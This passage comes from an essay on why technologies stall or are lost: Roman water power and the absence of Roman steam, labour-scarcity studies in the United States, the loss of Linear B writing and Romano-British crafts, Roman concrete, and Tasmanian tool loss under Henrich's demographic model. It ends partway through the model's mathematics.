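Finley put more weight on what rich people wanted than on what labour cost. Reviewing several of his books for the London Review of Books in 1982, the social theorist Jon Elster read the argument as an explanation based on the "social psychology of the wealthy". On this reading, skill and capital were both available, but the ancient elite thought manual work degrading because slaves did it, put their money into land, and didn't regard efficiency as a goal.

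Elster generally admired Finley but noticed that he contradicted this in a later essay. Finley asked what scope there had been for growth before people had machines that didn't run on muscle, then immediately mentioned that the water-mill existed but that people made little use of it. Lack of opportunity and lack of motivation are rival explanations, and the water-mill is evidence against the first.

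The evidence for contempt comes largely from books by landowners. In *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, Devereaux (2022), a historian of the Roman army and economy, notes that several of the main claims behind Finley's view have proved wrong since the 1970s. Archaeologists have found a large trade in bulk staples, and Roman accounting was more sophisticated than Finley believed. Devereaux thinks that much of what Finley took for a general aversion to profit was a pose that even the elite did not live by.

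Some ancient texts are also evidence against the idea that slave labour held back machines. Antipater of Thessalonica, a poet of about the first century BC, celebrated the water-mill by telling the women who ground grain by hand to sleep late, because water nymphs now did the work. The biographer Suetonius describes an engineer who offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to haul columns up to the Capitol. Vespasian declined, saying he had to be allowed to feed the common people. He was protecting paid jobs, not slavery, and he rewarded the engineer handsomely, though writers often quote the story as proof of Roman hostility to machines.

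An essay on Greek automata from the Stanford Humanities Center makes a stronger claim, that a slave economy will never invent a technology that overthrows it. The essay cites Aristotle, who wrote in the *Politics* that masters would have no need of slaves if tools could do their own work on command. The claim seems too neat, because a mill owner could build a mill just to get cheaper flour, without thinking about the fate of slavery.

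Slaves could be inventive. Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, argues that skilled slaves who hoped to earn their freedom through their work had a reason to improve it. Slavery also moved people with technical skills across borders and language barriers and concentrated them in large cities, at a time when few free people moved far. Rihll suggests that slavery was perhaps the main way technology spread in such societies.

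How well this worked depended on whether owners kept their promises of freedom, which the law let them withdraw. Finley thought owners generally had to honour such offers or lose the benefit of making them. Elster replied that this holds for owners as a class but not for each one, because a single owner could cheat a slave while relying on other owners' reputation for honesty. Rihll's argument probably applies best to craftsmen in large households, where other slaves were watching, and hardly at all to people chained in a mine.

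### How far water power spread

A water-wheel replaced muscle without burning anything. The simplest vertical type, the undershot wheel, dips its paddles into a stream. The overshot wheel takes water from a channel at the top, and the water's weight turns it. Landels puts the best efficiency at about 22% for an undershot wheel and 65% or even 70% for an overshot one.

An undershot wheel with paddles of a tenth of a square metre, in a stream moving at 1.5 metres a second, does about half the work of a man on a treadmill. The same flow of water (about 140 litres a second) fed to an overshot wheel 2.1 metres across produces 2 to 2.5 horsepower, the work of 20 to 25 men. However, the overshot wheel could cost four or five times as much because it needed a pit and often a long raised channel. Someone who only wanted to turn one pair of millstones might sensibly have chosen the undershot wheel.

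In 1984 the Swedish archaeologist Örjan Wikander overturned historians' belief that the Romans knew about water-mills but barely used them, and that the mills became common only in the early Middle Ages. As Wilson explains in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, written references to mills rise sharply in the fourth and fifth centuries, but so do the kinds of writing likely to mention a mill, such as law codes, saints' lives and monastic charters. Most surviving earlier literature is poetry, history, drama or philosophy, whose writers had little reason to discuss milling. No literary source from the second or third century mentions a water-mill, yet most of the mills that archaeologists had found by 1984 date from those centuries.

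In the two decades that followed, the number of known sites tripled and the peak in the second and third centuries became sharper. Wilson considers whether the peak might only reflect which mills survived, since Romans often built in stone, which lasts. But many of the known Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden, and millstones can reveal a site of any period. Rivers that change course have also had longer to destroy the older mills. Wilson concludes that the peak is real. The reasoning is good, but a count of excavated sites can't show what share of Roman flour came from water-mills.

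The number of excavated water-mills falls after the third century, just when scarcer labour should have made them more attractive. This doesn't fit the older chronology, which would strongly support the thesis that slave labour held back machines. *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries* (Munro, 2002) keeps to that chronology, in which the water-mill spread widely only in the fourth or fifth century, as slaves and other labour grew scarce.

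The most impressive Roman site is Barbegal, near Arles in southern France. *Reconstructing the hydraulics of the world's first industrial complex* (Passchier, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2020) describes 16 wheels in two parallel rows of eight, running down a hillside. An aqueduct fed the top of each row, and each wheel's basin supplied the wheel below, so the same water turned eight wheels. If each wheel produced the 2 to 2.5 horsepower that Landels suggests, the complex could do the work of 320 to 400 men.

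The woodwork at Barbegal has rotted away, but the hard water left a crust of calcium carbonate on it, and pieces of the crust preserve the shape of the timber. Passchier and colleagues reconstructed one wooden channel with a bend of about 40 degrees. They compared three ways of fitting it into the mill with the pattern of the crust, which showed where water had overflowed the sides, and only an overshot wheel matched. The bend reduced the water's fall by at least 20 centimetres but may have kept the flow steadier in a cramped basin. The team knows of no equivalent in any other mill, ancient or modern. The crust also preserves saw marks evenly spaced about 5 millimetres apart, the oldest known trace of a mechanical saw cutting wood.

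The mills ran for about a century and stopped in the third century, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Layers of carbonate provide insight into the world of the ancient Romans*. *The second century CE Roman watermills of Barbegal*, an earlier analysis of the crusts, found regular breaks of several months. Idle months weaken the incentive to build a mill, because it has to save more in the months when it works, but somebody still thought these mills worth building an aqueduct for.

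Mining used water on an even larger scale. In Spain, Roman engineers built reservoirs above the workings and released the water all at once to sweep away soil and rubble. At Três Minas in Portugal, archaeologists have found hundreds of stone anvils with regular hollows worn into them, a sign that machines crushed the ore. Scholars dispute whether water drove those machines. In a 2002 article, Wilson argues that water power was widespread and varied by the first century AD and did economically critical work. The archaeologist Kevin Greene had already re-examined Finley's case in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000) and found it too dependent on literary texts and too dismissive of the archaeology.

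Greene and Wilson have refuted the strong claim that slavery prevented the spread of machines in the Roman world. Romans built large labour-saving machines while they held millions of slaves. Slavery may still have slowed the spread of machines. The number of mills in the empire can't settle this, because nobody knows how many would have been built without slavery. Slaves were also most concentrated in Italy, so a mill in Gaul may be poor evidence of the choices Italian slaveholders made. A better test would compare regions with many slaves and regions with few, but the surviving evidence is probably too patchy.

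### Two modern tests of scarce labour

Economists have tested the weaker claim in the twentieth-century United States, where employers suddenly lost workers for reasons unrelated to new machinery.

In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the great Mississippi flood of 1927, which covered roughly 26,000 square miles of a region where white landowners relied on poorly paid Black labourers and sharecroppers. They compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry, following both for decades before and after. The flooded counties' Black population fell at once as many of these workers left, and it did not recover. Over the following decades, landowners in the flooded counties mechanised more and farmed with more capital than those in the dry counties.

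Landowners had tried hard to stop people leaving, which suggests that they preferred cheap labour to modern equipment and bought the equipment because they had lost the labour. This is close to what the slavery thesis predicts. These workers were legally free, but violence, debt and discrimination limited where they could go, so their position was closer to slavery than that of ordinary wage earners. The flood also damaged land and buildings, and some rebuilding would have brought newer equipment anyway. But rebuilding better explains a burst of investment after 1927 than a gap that widened over time.

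In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel studied the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms each season since 1942. The US government ended the programme after 1964, excluding nearly half a million workers a year, hoping to raise farm wages for Americans. Clemens, Lewis and Postel found that wages then rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on braceros than in states that had used few or none. Farmers in the heavily reliant states had adopted machines where they could and otherwise cut back on some crops.

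Tomato harvesting changed fastest, with machines picking under 5% of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95% by 1968. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had developed the harvester, and a tomato tough enough to withstand it, before the programme ended, but growers had little reason to buy the machine until then. For crops such as asparagus and strawberries, which had no workable harvester, losing workers didn't quickly lead to one.

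These studies are good evidence that cheap labour can hold back the adoption of existing machines, and they make it plausible that Rome built fewer water-mills because of slavery. They are much weaker evidence about invention, which Hero's ball still needed before it could become a useful engine. A labour shortage in Alexandria would have made a good steam engine more valuable, but no easier to invent.

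### Coal, pumps and thread

Slavery plays little part in Devereaux's explanation of why Rome had no industrial revolution. The explanation starts with how terrible early steam engines were. Nobody would have paid to improve them unless somebody found them useful in that state.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 let steam into a cylinder and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine was jerky and burned huge amounts of fuel, but it could pump water, and coal mines had fuel on site. Owners of gold or iron mines would have had to haul fuel in, and more men or horses would usually have been cheaper.

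Britain had deep coal mines because it was short of wood. Only about 15% of England was forest by the year 1000, and the share kept falling. From the sixteenth century, people increasingly heated their homes with coal, and once miners had used up the seams near the surface, they dug below the water table. Pumping water out of these mines kept steam engines in use while engineers made them more efficient and gave them a smooth rotary motion, most famously in James Watt's engine of 1776.

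Those better engines then needed a use outside the mines, and textile manufacturing provided one. Spinning took at least 80% of the labour of turning fibre into cloth, and faster looms had worsened the shortage of thread. The spinning jenny of 1765 let one person spin many threads at once. Manufacturers powered larger versions of such machines first with water-wheels and then with steam.

According to Devereaux, Rome had none of this. Romans spun by hand with a weighted stick, and their looms could not have kept up with much more thread. Rome also had no cannon makers, who in later Europe spent three centuries learning to produce strong metal cylinders. On this account, Roman steam power doesn't belong on a list of technologies that stalled, because it was never improving.

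"None" is too strong. Rome ruled Britain and its coal for more than three centuries, and people there burned some of it for heat. Roman potteries, some of which could fire tens of thousands of pots at once, needed a lot of fuel, and mills, saws and ore-crushers needed power. Roman miners also dug well below the water table, and at Rio Tinto in Spain they drained the workings with a series of large wheels. The cannon argument is also weak for the earliest engines, since Newcomen's first cylinders were brass and worked at low pressure, though precise boring mattered more for Watt's engines.

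Devereaux's argument survives these objections in a narrower form, which is that Rome had several of the ingredients, but not in the same place. Rio Tinto was a copper and silver mine, where people turned the drainage wheels by treading them. Romans dug coal only where it came to the surface, as Landels notes, and there is no evidence of deep coal mines that would have needed pumps. The mines that did need pumps had no cheap fuel.

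A harder problem is that the industrial revolution happened only once, so a historian can describe the route Britain took but can't show that every step was necessary. Devereaux accepts that other routes may have been possible. Jason Crawford summarises the essay in *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* (The Roots of Progress) but prefers a broader explanation, that the Romans lacked too many earlier inventions, including cast iron, the printing press and the mechanical clock. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the Romans lacked them, since most of those inventions used materials the Romans had. A printing press, for instance, is similar to a wine press. Slavery could be part of the reason, if it discouraged educated people from tinkering, but nobody has found a way to measure that.

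Rome's farming economy did grow, with better markets, wider trade and more mills and presses. Devereaux credits much of this growth to political conditions: a single currency, common customs rules and seas fairly free of pirates. These conditions let useful techniques spread across the empire. But they depended on institutions that could fail, and much of the prosperity was lost when the western empire broke up.

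## Writing in Mycenaean Greece and industry in Roman Britain: two collapses

When an institution fails, the skills it supported can disappear with it. Around 1200 BC the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and as far as we know the mainland Greeks then wrote nothing for about four centuries. After Roman rule in Britain ended in about AD 410, people there stopped using coins, making wheel-turned pottery, firing tiles and building with mortar.

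Mycenaean writing depended on a single kind of employer. Roman Britain's industries had many customers, but the potters, tilers and masons all relied on the same roads, coins and markets. Ironworking continued in parts of Britain because local people still needed iron, and Latin writing outlived the western empire largely because the Church, as well as the state, had needed it.

### The palace scribes

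Mycenaean scribes wrote an early form of Greek in Linear B, a script of about 200 signs, some for syllables and others for whole words or goods. Petrakis (2025) describes how, between about 1400 and 1200 BC, the script spread to regions that had never had a literate administration, until officials were using it at palace sites from Thessaly to Crete. A count of the places with writing in those centuries would have shown growth and no sign of the collapse that followed.

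The scribes wrote on damp clay, which they could wet and reuse. The tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces happened to bake them. At Pylos, in south-western Greece, excavators found about 1,300 tablets, which record the palace's workers, land, supplies and debts over a period of between two and five months. Evrenopoulos (2024), in *Scribes and their handnotes*, argues that these tablets were short-lived working notes, because so many have blank lines, erasures and hurried signs.

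Scholars estimate the number of scribes by comparing handwriting. *Scribal Organization and Palatial Activity* (1984) counts 32 at Pylos: 25 identified securely, six probable, and one more who drew the sign for "man" in a distinctive way. According to Evrenopoulos, recent studies identify 38 to 42, and the true figure could be as high as 50. Cartledge and Spawforth estimate that about 50 scribes worked at Pylos at any one time, and about 100 at Knossos, on Crete.

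Petrakis lists eleven sites, one of them uncertain. If Knossos had 100 scribes and each of the others had as many as Pylos, about 600 people in the Mycenaean world could write. This probably overestimates the number of working scribes, because several of the sites were small, but it leaves out anyone who knew the script and wrote nothing in the last few months, since we can only count people by their handwriting.

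### Why nobody went on writing

Pylos burned in about 1200 BC. Mycenae, Tiryns and Thebes suffered major destruction within a few decades of that date. The palace at Knossos had burned earlier, probably in the fourteenth century. Nobody has found a Linear B tablet later than these fires. The earliest surviving Greek alphabetic inscriptions date from the eighth century BC, which leaves a gap of 400 years or more.

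The Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenician one and took nothing from Linear B. Knowledge of the old script was lost completely, and nobody could read it again until Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered it in 1952.

A skill that passes from master to apprentice dies out if one generation trains no apprentices. A scribe who was 20 when Pylos burned would almost certainly have been dead by 1130 BC. Surviving scribes could have taught others until then, so the open question is why nobody wanted to learn.

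Mycenaeans probably had no use for writing outside the palace. Palaima's *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (1987) points to the lack of any clearly personal writing in Linear B. Early users of the alphabet, by contrast, scratched boasts, jokes and verses on cups and rocks. *Literacy in the Late Bronze Age Aegean* adds that Mycenaean law was oral, so nobody needed a scribe to draw up a contract or record a judgment.

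Mycenaean writing survives only on baked clay, so any letters or poems on leather or wood could have rotted. But broken pots also last for millennia, and archaeologists have dug up vast numbers of Mycenaean ones without finding the kind of scribbles that are common on later Greek pottery.

Even the accounts were hard to use without the people who kept them. Evrenopoulos notes that the abbreviation "ko" could mean a boy or coriander, and that "O" meant a debt to some scribes but a type of fitting to another. Palaces also used some signs of their own. Scribes probably had to ask each other what an entry meant, which worked well enough while they shared a building. There is no evidence that anyone kept the script secret, as the Byzantines later did with the recipe for Greek fire.

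The history of Tiryns counts against the idea that writing disappeared because the scribes died or because the population fell overall. After the fire, a large settlement grew up there, and its leaders built a new hall inside the ruins of the old throne room. Potters went on making and painting elaborate vases. But excavators have found no tablets from this period, presumably because the new rulers no longer ran an economy that needed clerks.

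On Cyprus, unlike in mainland Greece, writing survived the upheavals around 1200 BC. Bronze Age Cypriots had a syllabic script related to Linear B, which they put on pots, metal objects and small clay balls at many sites. Greek speakers on the island were still using a descendant of that script nearly a thousand years later. Cyprus may also have suffered less damage than the mainland, so the number of people who had a use for writing may not fully explain the difference.

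Not everyone accepts the length of the gap. Waal (2024) describes the conventional view that Mycenaeans used Linear B only for palace administration, and the paper's title, *Closing the Gap*, suggests doubt about the period without writing that is supposed to have followed. Greeks may well have had the alphabet for some time before they wrote it on anything durable. This would shorten the period without writing, but it wouldn't change the fact that Linear B was lost.

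### Britain after the Romans

Roman Britain's economy was much broader than a Mycenaean palace's, and no single employer's failure could have ended most of its crafts. Yet Britain lost more of its crafts than almost any other part of the western empire. Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian and archaeologist at Oxford, gives the best-known explanation in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005).

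Even fairly poor people in Roman Britain used pottery that professionals had thrown on a wheel and fired in large kilns. Soldiers on Hadrian's Wall, in the far north, cooked in pots from Dorset, on the south coast. By the middle of the fifth century these industries had disappeared. Most people in the south and east then used crude handmade pots, and in parts of the west and north people made no pottery at all.

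Ward-Perkins argues that specialisation made this fall so deep. Professional potters make better and cheaper pots than a household can, so households stop making their own and forget how. But a professional needs many customers, as well as safe roads and small change to trade with them. If households are evenly spread, the number within reach grows with the square of the distance, so a potter whose pots travel 10 kilometres instead of 40 has only a sixteenth as many potential customers. If those customers can't support a full-time potter, the potter goes back to farming, and families who have bought pots for generations must start making them with no experience.

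This would explain why Britain did not simply return to its pre-Roman way of life. Ward-Perkins thinks its economy became simpler than it had been in the late Iron Age, when people in the south-east already had coins and wheel-made pots. The argument applies generally to relying on distant specialists, so it could cover computer chips as well as pottery.

Coinage was part of the same failure. The Roman state had shipped coins to Britain to pay soldiers and officials, but new coinage is absent after AD 402, according to Chemistry World. When the pay stopped, traders lost their supply of small change and potters lost one of their biggest customers, the army. Mortared buildings needed quarries, lime kilns, carts and landowners rich enough to hire masons and tilers, and without them people went back to timber and thatch.

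Most of these skills came back from abroad, over several centuries:

| Craft | When it returned to lowland Britain | Where the skill probably came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mortared stone building | From about 600 | Italy and Gaul |
| Striking coins | About 620 to 630 | Gaul |
| Wheel-made pottery | About 700 on a slow wheel, the ninth century on a fast one | The Continent |
| Brick and roof tile | Twelfth century | The Continent |

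The monk Bede, writing in the early eighth century, describes one of these transfers. When Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Monkwearmouth in 674, he brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church "in the Roman manner", then sent for glassmakers because nobody in Britain knew their craft. Masonry and glassmaking count as disused rather than lost, since people elsewhere could still teach them and the best builders in Europe were no less skilled because Britain had none.

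Ward-Perkins's mechanism is persuasive, but the timing can't isolate its effect, because civil war, raids, the end of taxation, the army's departure and migration from across the North Sea all fell within a few decades. Some potteries were already shrinking before 400. A better test is a craft with plenty of local customers, which should have survived the loss of long-distance trade.

### Lead in the ice, iron in the mud

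There is almost no written evidence for British mining in this period, so researchers studied lead pollution instead. Ancient silver came largely from lead ore, and smelting the ore released lead into the air. Some of it drifted as far as Greenland and settled in the snow.

McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, melted 423 metres of ice core and measured the lead in it continuously. They dated the ice by counting its annual layers and estimate that their dates for antiquity are right to within a year or two. The earlier record had only 18 samples from 1100 BC to AD 800, while the new one has about 12 distinct readings for each year of the Roman era. They used a model of the winds to estimate European emissions from the lead in the ice. The estimated totals could be wrong by a factor of two, but the trend is much less uncertain.

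Emissions in the first two centuries of the empire were almost four times as high as in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in AD 165, and reached their lowest point in the third century. The first major recovery came only around 750.

That puts the large fall about 245 years before the end of Roman rule in Britain. For most of those years the empire still had mints, roads and an army, and its smelters still knew how to extract lead. The Greenland record is therefore good evidence that output collapsed, but poor evidence that people lost any technical knowledge.

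Lead in Greenland ice is also an uneven measure of output. According to the wind model, a mine just east of the Rhine left up to five times as much lead in Greenland per tonne emitted as one in southern Spain, so opening a German mine could look like a boom in total output. From the late third century, Rome relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, which reduced the demand for new silver. McConnell and colleagues take the long slump in lead as a sign that Roman society recovered badly from epidemics. They may be right, but the change in currency probably kept lead levels low for longer.

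Peat bogs preserve a more local record, which varies a lot from place to place (Longman, Ersek and Veres 2020, *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*). Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, combined 19 peat records from across Europe. They compared the isotopes in each sample with those of about 7,000 ores and counted the matches. The average count falls from about 63 to about 42 in the early Middle Ages. The amount of lead did not necessarily fall by the same proportion, since a mixture from several mines may match none of them. In one bog in central France, however, the count was higher in the early Middle Ages than under the Romans.

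The only detailed record from a British metal-producing centre comes from Aldborough in Yorkshire, a Roman town beside one of Europe's largest lead fields. For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (2025), Loveluck, Millett and colleagues drilled nearly six metres of sediment from an old river channel 500 metres from the town. They cut the relevant part into two-centimetre slices and measured 56 elements in each. They divided the amounts of lead, silver and iron by the amount of titanium to remove the effect of natural dust.

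Metalworking seems to have continued after Roman government ended, since pollution did not drop sharply soon after 410. Lead pollution fell slightly from an already low level, then rose slowly from the middle of the fifth century to the middle of the sixth. Iron pollution also dipped a little before rising until the mid-500s. Metalworkers still seem to have chosen their ores and burned coal as their Roman predecessors had. Pollution from all the metals fell sharply only in the second half of the sixth century, perhaps because of the epidemics that spread across Europe from the 540s. Iron pollution had begun to recover by the early seventh century, and around 900 it was more than double its later medieval level.

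Loveluck and colleagues use this result to dispute the historian Robin Fleming's account of a total economic collapse, proposing that "islands" of communities kept producing metal. The headline of the University of Cambridge's *Britain's economy boomed after Romans, Aldborough study reveals* overstates the research, which found a slow rise from a low level in one Yorkshire river channel.

The study's main weakness is its dating. The margin of error is wide before about 1100, because one radiocarbon date did not fit the rest, and Loveluck and colleagues trust only trends that last several decades. They support the early part of the record by showing that the later part matches documented booms, wars and plagues. The match is encouraging, but medieval England had so many wars and plagues that a dip in almost any decade could be matched to one.

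The chemical evidence leaves some doubt about whether people were smelting ore in the fifth century. Arsenic and iron levels rise and fall together from the early sixth century, which is typical of places that smelt iron ore, but they do not before then. Some of the fifth-century iron could therefore have come from smiths reworking Roman scrap, which would be a more fragile kind of continuity than smelting.

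Even taken at face value, the Aldborough evidence fits Ward-Perkins's argument better than it first appears. Every farmer needed iron, and smelters could make it in small furnaces close to the ore, the fuel and their customers. A potter supplying half of Britain depended on many more conditions. The sediment is strong evidence that not everything collapsed at once, but it isn't evidence that the potteries survived.

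### What happened to Roman concrete

Most of the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete survived, although lists of lost technologies often include it and even some specialists write of its "now lost secrets". Roman builders burned limestone to make quicklime, mixed it with volcanic ash and water, and packed the mortar around lumps of rock or brick. The lime reacts with the ash to form a binder that sets even under water.

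It is uncertain when the builders added the water. A builder can soak quicklime into a soft paste and then add the ash, or mix dry quicklime with the ash and add water afterwards. The second method, called hot mixing, makes the mixture heat up as it sets.

In *Hot mixing*, Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) studied mortar from the city wall of Privernum, south-east of Rome. It is full of small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers often attributed to poor mixing. Seymour and colleagues argue that hot mixing produced the lumps and that the lumps help the concrete repair itself. When a crack runs through a lump, water dissolves some of the lump's calcium, which then crystallises in the crack and seals it.

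They tested the idea by adding quicklime to modern concrete, splitting the samples and setting the pieces 0.5 millimetres apart. Water ran through the gap at 10 to 30 litres an hour at first, but almost stopped within one to three weeks. It kept flowing through a sample without quicklime. Ordinary concrete can close cracks of only up to about 0.2 millimetres by itself. However, the samples contained modern Portland cement, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that it is why Roman walls still stand.

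Better evidence that Romans used hot mixing came from a building site in Pompeii that the eruption of AD 79 buried during construction. MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* reports that researchers found fragments of quicklime already mixed into a dry pile of volcanic ash there. Admir Masic, who led the work, has a company that sells concrete inspired by Roman methods, so he has an interest in the answer, but the pile is hard to explain in any other way. At least one crew mixed its concrete hot, though Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* cautions that it is hard to tell how many others did.

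The white lumps alone may not prove that Roman builders used hot mixing. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, near Rome, and found similar features but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. Badly burned limestone and incomplete soaking could have produced them. All the lime had turned to calcite over the centuries, so nobody can tell what state it was in when the builders used it. If Zhu and colleagues are right, this weakens the evidence for hot mixing from Privernum but does not affect the evidence from Pompeii.

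The architect Vitruvius wrote a building manual in the first century BC, but it doesn't settle how the Romans mixed their lime. Readers have usually taken it to say that water was added to the lime first. Seymour and colleagues point out that Vitruvius uses one Latin word for preparing plaster and another for preparing structural lime, and suggest that the second could mean hot mixing. A Roman foreman would have known which method was meant. Such tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions don't fully convey, can be lost even when the instructions survive.

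Medieval builders kept much of the rest. They never stopped burning lime in Italy and Gaul, and they filled thick walls with rubble and lime mortar, much as the Romans had. Scribes were still copying Vitruvius in about 800, the date of the oldest surviving manuscript. At Northampton, archaeologists have uncovered rotating mortar mixers from around the eighth century, and their size suggests that builders were using mortar in large quantities. When the engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar for the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, he knew that volcanic ash would make it set under water, and he had the ash shipped from Italy.

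Western Europeans stopped building concrete vaults and harbours on the Roman scale mainly because nobody was paying for them. The methods fell into disuse, and the only knowledge lost was a small part, the exact habits of the crews. That loss has mattered less than its fame suggests. Scientific American reported in July 2026 that the obstacle to copying Roman methods today is the steel that reinforces most modern concrete. Fresh concrete is alkaline, which protects the steel from rust, but the slow reaction with carbon dioxide that strengthened the latrine at Hadrian's Villa removes that protection.

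### Why Latin survived

People who wrote in Latin also lost their main employer when the western empire fell. Its tax offices, law courts and army had needed far more clerks than all the Mycenaean palaces together. But the Church needed people who could read scripture, conduct services and write to bishops in other kingdoms, and it trained them itself.

We can see the difference this made in Britain, where the Church survived only in the west. People there carved Latin inscriptions on memorial stones, and in the sixth century the monk Gildas wrote a long Latin attack on the rulers of the day. In the east, where newcomers from across the North Sea brought other gods, Latin writing disappeared. It returned to Kent in 597 with missionaries from Rome, and within a few years King Æthelberht had a written law code. The Mycenaeans, whose law was oral, apparently never used writing for this purpose.

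The Church also had many separate houses, so one could replace what another had lost. In the 890s King Alfred complained that hardly anyone in southern England could still translate a letter from Latin, and he recruited scholars from Mercia, Wales, Francia and Saxony to help revive learning. A Greek town in 1150 BC could not have found a teacher of Linear B abroad.

Latin had other advantages too. Its alphabet of 23 letters was much easier to learn than Linear B's roughly 200 signs, and people had used Latin across half a continent for everything from poetry to shopping lists. It would probably have lasted longer than Linear B even without the Church. But the Church preserved only the kinds of writing it needed. For centuries after the Romans left, almost nobody in Britain wrote things like the letter once sent to a fort near Hadrian's Wall about a parcel of socks and underpants, or the curses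 that visitors to the baths at Bath had scratched on sheets of lead against whoever stole their cloaks.

### Does "collapse" overstate it?

Many archaeologists think "collapse" is too dramatic a word for changes that took decades and varied from region to region. They have good evidence in Britain. At Chedworth in Gloucestershire, somebody laid a new mosaic floor in a villa after about 424, when mosaic craftsmen had supposedly gone. At Tintagel in Cornwall, people were importing wine and fine tableware from the Mediterranean around 500. Together with the evidence of metalworkers at Aldborough, these finds leave little support for the idea that the whole island fell into ruin in 410.

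The Mycenaean world also ended over many years. The fires at Knossos and Pylos may have been more than a century apart, and Tiryns prospered after its palace was gone.

These objections apply much better to whole societies than to particular crafts. A society can decline slowly while a specialised industry within it fails quickly, because the industry needs a minimum number of customers to survive. British potters may have lost trade gradually for fifty years, but by about 450 nobody was making wheel-turned pots on any scale. Linear B also went from daily use at Pylos to no use at all.

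Any estimate of how often technologies fail, if based on such cases, depends on the unit counted. Post-Roman Britain is one collapse if the unit is the province, but at least four if it is the craft, with ironworking as a survival. If the unit is western Europe as a whole, there was no collapse, because masons in Gaul and Italy kept working.

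## Tasmania: small populations and the loss of complex skills

People in prehistoric Tasmania stopped making some of the tools their ancestors had made, without any political collapse or military withdrawal. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea flooded the land bridge between Tasmania and mainland Australia. A few thousand people then lived on the island without outside contact until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century.

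The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that isolation was enough to cause the losses, because it left too few people to learn from. On this theory, a society can lose a skill it still needs even if none of its institutions fail. An economist had already used Tasmania's isolation to argue that larger populations make faster progress. But archaeologists disagree about how much Tasmanians lost, and tests of the link between population and technology have given mixed results.

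### What people stopped making

The clearest change is in bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, had one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned seeing one.

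Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and absent everywhere after about 3,800 years ago. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that seal bones continue long after the fish bones stop. Even if Tasmanians did give up fishing, they may not have forgotten how. European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted by eating fish and refused it when offered, which sounds more like a custom than a lost skill.

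The evidence on clothing is indirect because no ice-age garment survives. Wear on the old bone tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothes, which they would have needed during the ice age. In historical times Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on their bodies, while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

Longer lists of Tasmanian losses include boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and barbed spears, but Henrich says only that Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" such things. Mainlanders could have invented some of them after the sea rose. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up.

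Bone points were also easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Vaesen and colleagues argue that the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters that Tasmanians kept making were harder to make, but Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that swimmers often had to pull. Both sides agree that some stone tools became more refined. Tasmanians made them smaller and finer and brought the stone from farther away.

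European observers recorded about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania, while mainland Australians had hundreds more. This comparison covers only equipment and is not a ranking of the people who used it. Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge in songs, dances and stories, which leave no trace in the ground. Henrich assumes in his model that people everywhere have the same mental abilities. He rejects the suggestion by Rhys Jones, the archaeologist who described the losses at Rocky Cape, that Tasmanians underwent a "slow strangulation of the mind".

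Jones also claimed in 1977 that Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire. There is no good evidence for this. As Taylor explains in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* (2008), the claim depends entirely on a few ambiguous written accounts, and archaeology can hardly settle the question. It spread because Jones was a persuasive writer and narrated a successful film, *The Last Tasmanian*. (The title was wrong too, since thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians live on the island today.)

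Tasmanians used fire with skill. The press release *Scientists uncover earliest evidence of fire use to manage Tasmanian landscape* reports, based on charcoal and pollen in ancient mud, that people were burning vegetation to open up the land more than 41,000 years ago. Aboriginal Heritage Tasmania's *Aboriginal Cultural Burning* describes the small, cool fires that later generations lit to clear undergrowth and prevent larger fires. Neither source shows how Tasmanians started fires, but the claim that they couldn't does not belong on a list of lost technologies.

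### Copying the best expert

Henrich's model assumes that people try to copy whoever is best at a skill, and that most of them end up worse than that person, though a lucky few end up better. Whether the skill improves or declines over generations depends on whether those few make up for everyone else's losses.

Henrich assumes that people's level of skill, such as how straight an arrow they can make, follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. If the most common level is m and the spread is β, the average is m + 0.577β. The best of N learners has, on average, a skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N), which is β ln N above the average learner.

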